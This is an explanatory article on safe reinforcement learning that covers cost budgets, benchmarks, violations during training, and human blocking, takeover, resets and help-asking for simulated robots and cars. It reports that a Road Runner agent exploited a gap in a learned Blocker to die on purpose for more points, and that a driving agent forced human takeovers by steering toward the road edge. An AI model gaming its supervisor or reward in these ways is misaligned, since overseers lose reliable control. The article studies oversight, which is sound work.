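The underestimate makes the car exceed its budget by half, but it gives the car plenty of experience on the fast street, which can correct the error. The overestimate keeps the car within budget but reduces its experience there, so it needs 50% more trips to collect the same number of observations. If its estimate were so high that it never took the fast street, it would collect none.

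CAL's margin can also rule out safe actions until the agent has enough data about them. Wu and colleagues found that setting k, which scales the margin, too high reduced reward.

Heavy reuse of data can make an agent too cautious as well as not cautious enough. The original CAL experiments used 20 updates per interaction and graded costs, such as the robot's speed. When Li and colleagues used costs of only 0 or 1, that many updates quickly made the policy overcautious, so they reduced the number to one.

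*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cautious agent in a risky grid world that settled on a poor policy because it had not explored enough to find the right route. The paper's method, ORAC, solved this by exploring actions with high plausible reward and low plausible cost. ORAC is designed to produce a policy that is safe at deployment, but it does not guarantee safety during exploration.

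Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce caution by using the whole budget. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, as in the two-street car example, then the best policy within the budget uses all of it. Each update of their method makes two changes. One improves reward while leaving cost roughly the same. The other moves cost towards the budget, lowering it when the policy is over budget and raising it when the policy is under. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier that has fallen to zero cannot raise cost in this way.

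On one simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than two alternatives. Its cost stayed close to the budget, while theirs stayed well below it. Fan and colleagues built the method on PPO, so the experiment does not show how it would work with a replay buffer. The method also needs accurate cost estimates. If it underestimates cost by 5 and steers the estimate to the budget, the true cost will be 5 over. If the best policy is already safe, steering cost up to the budget adds violations without improving reward.

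### What the standard benchmarks measure

Most navigation tests in this field come from two related collections of simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) aimed to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. A robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box, and the objects' positions change at random in every episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, speed-limit tasks, tasks that rely on camera images and tasks with several agents.

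In both, the program calculates the cost. For example, a robot incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard area, touches a pillar, knocks a fragile vase or exceeds a speed limit. These tasks can show how well an agent keeps to a constraint that somebody has already written, but not whether anyone could write the right constraint for a kitchen or a hospital. Most tests of RLSF and TraCeS hide the cost function and have a script label the episodes. This does not fully solve the problem, because the labels still come from a simple written rule.

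Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They discuss the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that an agent could learn cost functions from human data, and suggest that these may transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. Safety Gym does not test this suggestion.

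Ray and colleagues recommend reporting three results: the finished policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. Multiplying the third by the number of steps gives the total cost of training. Many later comparisons report only the first two. The omission matters most for off-policy methods, because researchers often test them in separate episodes without the extra exploration used in training. The test cost can then be low while the agent is causing many violations in the episodes it learns from.

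### How the ranking changes when training counts

Li and colleagues report violations during both training and testing on three simulated driving tasks: overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and turning at a T-junction. Every method trained for 512,000 steps on each task, or about 36 hours of driving at four decisions a second. The table gives totals across the three tasks and counts collisions and departures from the road as unsafe events.

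| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test trips | Test trips that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC, modified | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

ORAC had 40% fewer unsafe events than CAL in testing but 2.7 times as many during training, so CAL ranks as safer when training events are counted. The same reversal occurs in each of the three tasks, where ORAC had 2 to 5 times as many unsafe training events as CAL. ORAC's test result is also less impressive than it looks, because it ran out of time on 887 of its 2,000 overtaking trips and so had fewer chances to crash while overtaking.

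COX-Q had the fewest unsafe events in the tests, but it had about 16% more than CAL in training. If future trips were divided equally among the three tasks, COX-Q's lower test rate would make up for its extra training events after about 33,000 trips, while ORAC would need about 400,000 trips. This assumes that unsafe events are equally harmful in training and in use. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per task, so the small difference between COX-Q and CAL in training may be due to chance.

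Of the five methods, CPPOPID had the most unsafe events in both training and testing. Unlike the off-policy methods, it discards old experience, and it probably did worse because it improved more slowly over the same number of steps. However, all five methods exceeded their budget of about one unsafe event per 1,000 trips. COX-Q had one per 43 trips in testing and about one every 84 seconds in training.

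## When should the learner ask a person or hand over control?

A driving instructor can brake before a pupil pulls out in front of a cyclist, even without a rule for how close is too close. Someone supervising a learning agent can likewise intervene without a rule, so nobody has to write a cost function that covers every danger. Labelling recordings for safety also relies on people recognising danger, but it happens too late to prevent the accidents recorded.

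The main forms of help require different knowledge.

| Form of help | What the person does | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops a proposed action so that a safe one replaces it | Which actions are dangerous |
| Takeover | Controls the agent until the danger has passed | How to do the task safely |
| Reset | Returns the agent to an earlier or safer state | When danger is near |
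| Answer | Shows the right action when the agent asks | What to do in that situation |

The first three usually require someone to watch all the time. An agent that asks for help leaves people free to do other work, but it has to detect when it needs help.

### Blocking actions before they happen

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested blocking on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker was then trained to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

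The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without supervision, but none in Pong or Space Invaders when supervised. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never to zero.

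An earlier Blocker had done much worse in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, which earned more points than the second. After 16 million frames, the agent found that the Blocker did not intervene when the character waited in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that maximises reward tends to find the errors in a learned supervisor, just as it does with a learned cost function.

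The Blocker could not be removed either. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, even after the agent had mastered the game. As the network continued to learn, it periodically forgot how bad the catastrophe was.

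### Why a better learner can need more supervision

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person sees for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours.

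Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. A data-efficient agent can increase the human time required, because it quickly stops producing the examples needed to train the Blocker. In other tasks it can reduce the time by reaching all the dangerous situations sooner. Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them.

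They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges. An agent in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge, and a person would have needed at least a year to supervise it. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the formula still applies to any system that learns to recognize danger from rare examples.

### Taking over while a car learns

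Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had people supervise a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel. Their method, HACO, uses no reward. It learns to prefer the person's actions to those the person overrode, and to need fewer takeovers. The table compares HACO with two versions of SAC that learned without human supervision, and counts collisions as violations.

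| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Violations in training | Successful test trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 2,770 | 82% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 1,840 | 73% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | about 30 | 83% |

HACO had about 61 times fewer violations during training than the Lagrangian version of SAC. Most of this reduction came from data efficiency, since HACO took 33 times fewer steps and its violation rate per step was only 1.8 times lower. The per-step comparison understates the supervisor's contribution, because SAC's average includes many late steps when its policy had already improved. But the finished HACO policy was no safer than SAC's, averaging 0.79 collisions per test trip, compared with 0.73 for SAC with a fixed penalty and 0.16 for the human expert.

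Li and colleagues at Tianjin University tested their method in the same simulator. People drove 14,800 of the 50,000 training steps, and there were about 32 collisions, only about 40% more than the human demonstrators had in the same number of steps. The finished policy averaged 0.31 collisions per test trip, compared with 1.00 for SAC. The researchers later trained a real vehicle on campus roads and reported how often people took over, but not how many collisions or near misses occurred.

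The more recent *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reduces the supervisor's effort. It shows the supervisor where the car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing. When the person takes over, the agent learns to prefer the correction in the current state and the next four predicted ones. Looking further ahead made learning worse, because the right action a second later may be different.

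With this method, people drove 2,900 of 10,000 steps, and the policy completed 76% of test trips after 12 minutes of training. With HACO, people drove 6,300 of 10,000 steps, and the policy completed 11% of test trips. All these results come from a simulator, so nobody could be injured if a person took over too late.

### Corrections that come too late

A takeover shows that something was wrong, but not exactly when it went wrong. By the time the supervisor reacts, the agent may already have started to correct its mistake. HACO therefore bases its penalty on how far the two actions differ in direction:

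penalty = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ) / (|aₙ| |aₕ|),

where aₙ is the agent's action and aₕ is the person's, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If both brake, the penalty is 0. If the person brakes while the agent accelerates, it is 2. When Li, Peng and Zhou charged a penalty of 1 for every takeover instead, the car learned never to move.

Removing the penalty also failed. The agent earned its highest scores while the person was driving, so it learned to force takeovers by heading for the edge of the road. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 driving method, also penalises both takeovers and violations.

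Ren and colleagues found that late and unnecessary takeovers also reduce the value of recordings from real roads. Training the driving model only to copy the recorded drivers raised its success rate from 70.9% to 75.3%, less than half the improvement from the researchers' full method. But it reduced success when another vehicle cut in, from 86.9% to 84.9%.

The full method generates versions of each correction that start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the model's original plan. A second network scores these alternatives. If one scores clearly better than what happened in the six seconds before the takeover, the model learns from it instead. The method replaced about a third of the examples in those six seconds, and replacing them much more freely gave slightly worse results.

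### Resetting a learner near danger

A supervisor who cannot do the task may still be able to move the agent away from danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta and colleagues give an automatic instructor a set of reset controllers. Each controller takes over in certain dangerous situations and returns the agent to a safer state. The instructor does not need to know how to do the task well or how the environment works.

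The choice of reset affects how fast the student learns. Suppose a robot must cross a frozen pond and reaches thin ice after 40 steps. If every mistake there sends it back to the start, 1,000 interactions allow only about 25 attempts at the difficult part. Moving it back two steps allows about 500 attempts, but gives it little practice on the rest of the route. The instructor observes the progress of earlier students to learn a curriculum, which is the sequence of resets to use at each stage.

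The student is safe only if the resets work. Resets are easy in a simulator, but Li, Peng and Zhou point out that instantly ending an attempt and starting again is impractical in the real world. A robot arm can often back away from a pot, but a car that has entered a junction cannot return to where it was. The instructor must also train several students to find a good curriculum, so the method saves interactions mainly when many later students will use that curriculum.

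### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

At the earlier example's risk of 0.001 per step, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. To raise that to 99%, each μₜ would have to be about 0.99999. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

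The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor. It can apply an answer to similar situations because the theory assumes local generalisation. This means that if two situations are a distance D apart, taking the mentor's action for one situation in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, where L is a fixed constant.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to have a catastrophe eventually. Their proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but learning which one tells the agent nothing about the other sections.

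Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

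### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some unknown distance. The agent can then infer from an answer at 30 metres what to do at many other distances. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of braking rules has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes at 40 metres but not at 30. The situations must also come from sufficiently spread-out distributions, unless the class meets a stricter condition.

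The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of policies that would have acted differently. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and compares the current situation with earlier ones where the mentor chose the action this policy proposes. If no earlier situation is close enough, it asks the mentor before acting. Learning from the answers makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each mistake.

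Plaut and colleagues prove that both the rate of asking and the regret then tend to zero as T grows. The decline can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks as

T^(−1/(4n + 2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1, a run must be 64 times as long to halve this share. With n = 10, it must be about 4.4 trillion times as long. The agent might need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem does not promise it.

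### When there is no second attempt

The 2024 analysis covers only how to avoid catastrophe. It leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar assumptions. Their result holds even if the environment has infinitely many states and nobody resets the agent.

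The "Heaven or Hell" example shows why help is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which by trying either one, but by then it cannot go back. A mentor can show it the right action beforehand.

Regret in this paper is the difference in total reward between the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state and then follow their own paths. Some earlier definitions compared them only in the states that the agent reached, so an agent stuck in Hell could count as optimal because no action there would help. Under the new definition, an agent with a 10% chance of an early mistake that forfeits all later reward loses, on average, about 10% of the possible reward. Since the average regret per step tends to zero, the chance of such a mistake must also tend to zero. The number of questions the agent asks the mentor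 grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

### Mentors who are slow, tired or wrong

Both theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't guarantee that the agent is safe if the mentor is unsafe. HACO's expert averaged 0.16 collisions per trip in the simulator, so an agent that imitated the expert perfectly would collide about once every six trips. A mentor can also misjudge the facts, as the remote worker in Austin did. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor is available, it may be better not to use such an agent at all.

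The theory also assumes that the answer arrives before the agent acts. A treatment policy that makes a decision every four hours can usually wait for a doctor, but a car moving at 20 metres per second covers 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds that people took to judge a frame of Pong. Taking control is harder than giving an answer, and *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes the first seconds after a driver takes over as a time of elevated risk. It measured how 41 drivers behaved during those seconds in a full-scale driving simulator. An agent on the road therefore has to ask early enough that it can still wait safely for the answer, for example by slowing down.

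Constant supervision is tiring as well as expensive. Each HACO session lasted about an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours. On that schedule, supervising one agent around the clock would take at least four people. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead has a second learned agent decide when and how to correct the first, with a person as a backstop. This reduces the need for human attention, but the second agent can miss dangers, as the Blocker did.

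### Measuring familiarity

Having the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations works only if its measure of similarity reflects danger. Two images of a school bus may be almost identical except for an extended stop arm, which means "wait". The agent will not ask if the measure rates these images as similar, but it will ask all the time if the measure is sensitive to every change in light or background.

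Disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks is a common substitute for distance. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how it can fail in a driving simulator. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, the agent needed help, but the networks did not disagree enough to trigger a request. In another case, their disagreement triggered a request on a bend that the agent could already handle.

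Their alternative, AIM, learns to predict when the agent's action will differ from the expert's. It starts with two trips on which the expert decides when to intervene. After that, the agent asks for help when the predicted disagreement is in the top 5% of predictions from its own earlier driving. As the agent improves, the predicted disagreement falls and it asks less often.

With about 2,000 steps of expert help, AIM completed 82% of test trips, compared with 58% and 60% for two methods based on disagreement between networks. The expert completed 84%. The expert was a trained neural network, so its help came without human delay or fatigue. AIM also drove about 5,800 of its 7,700 training steps without the expert. If its rule for requesting help had missed a dangerous action during those steps, the expert would not have corrected it.
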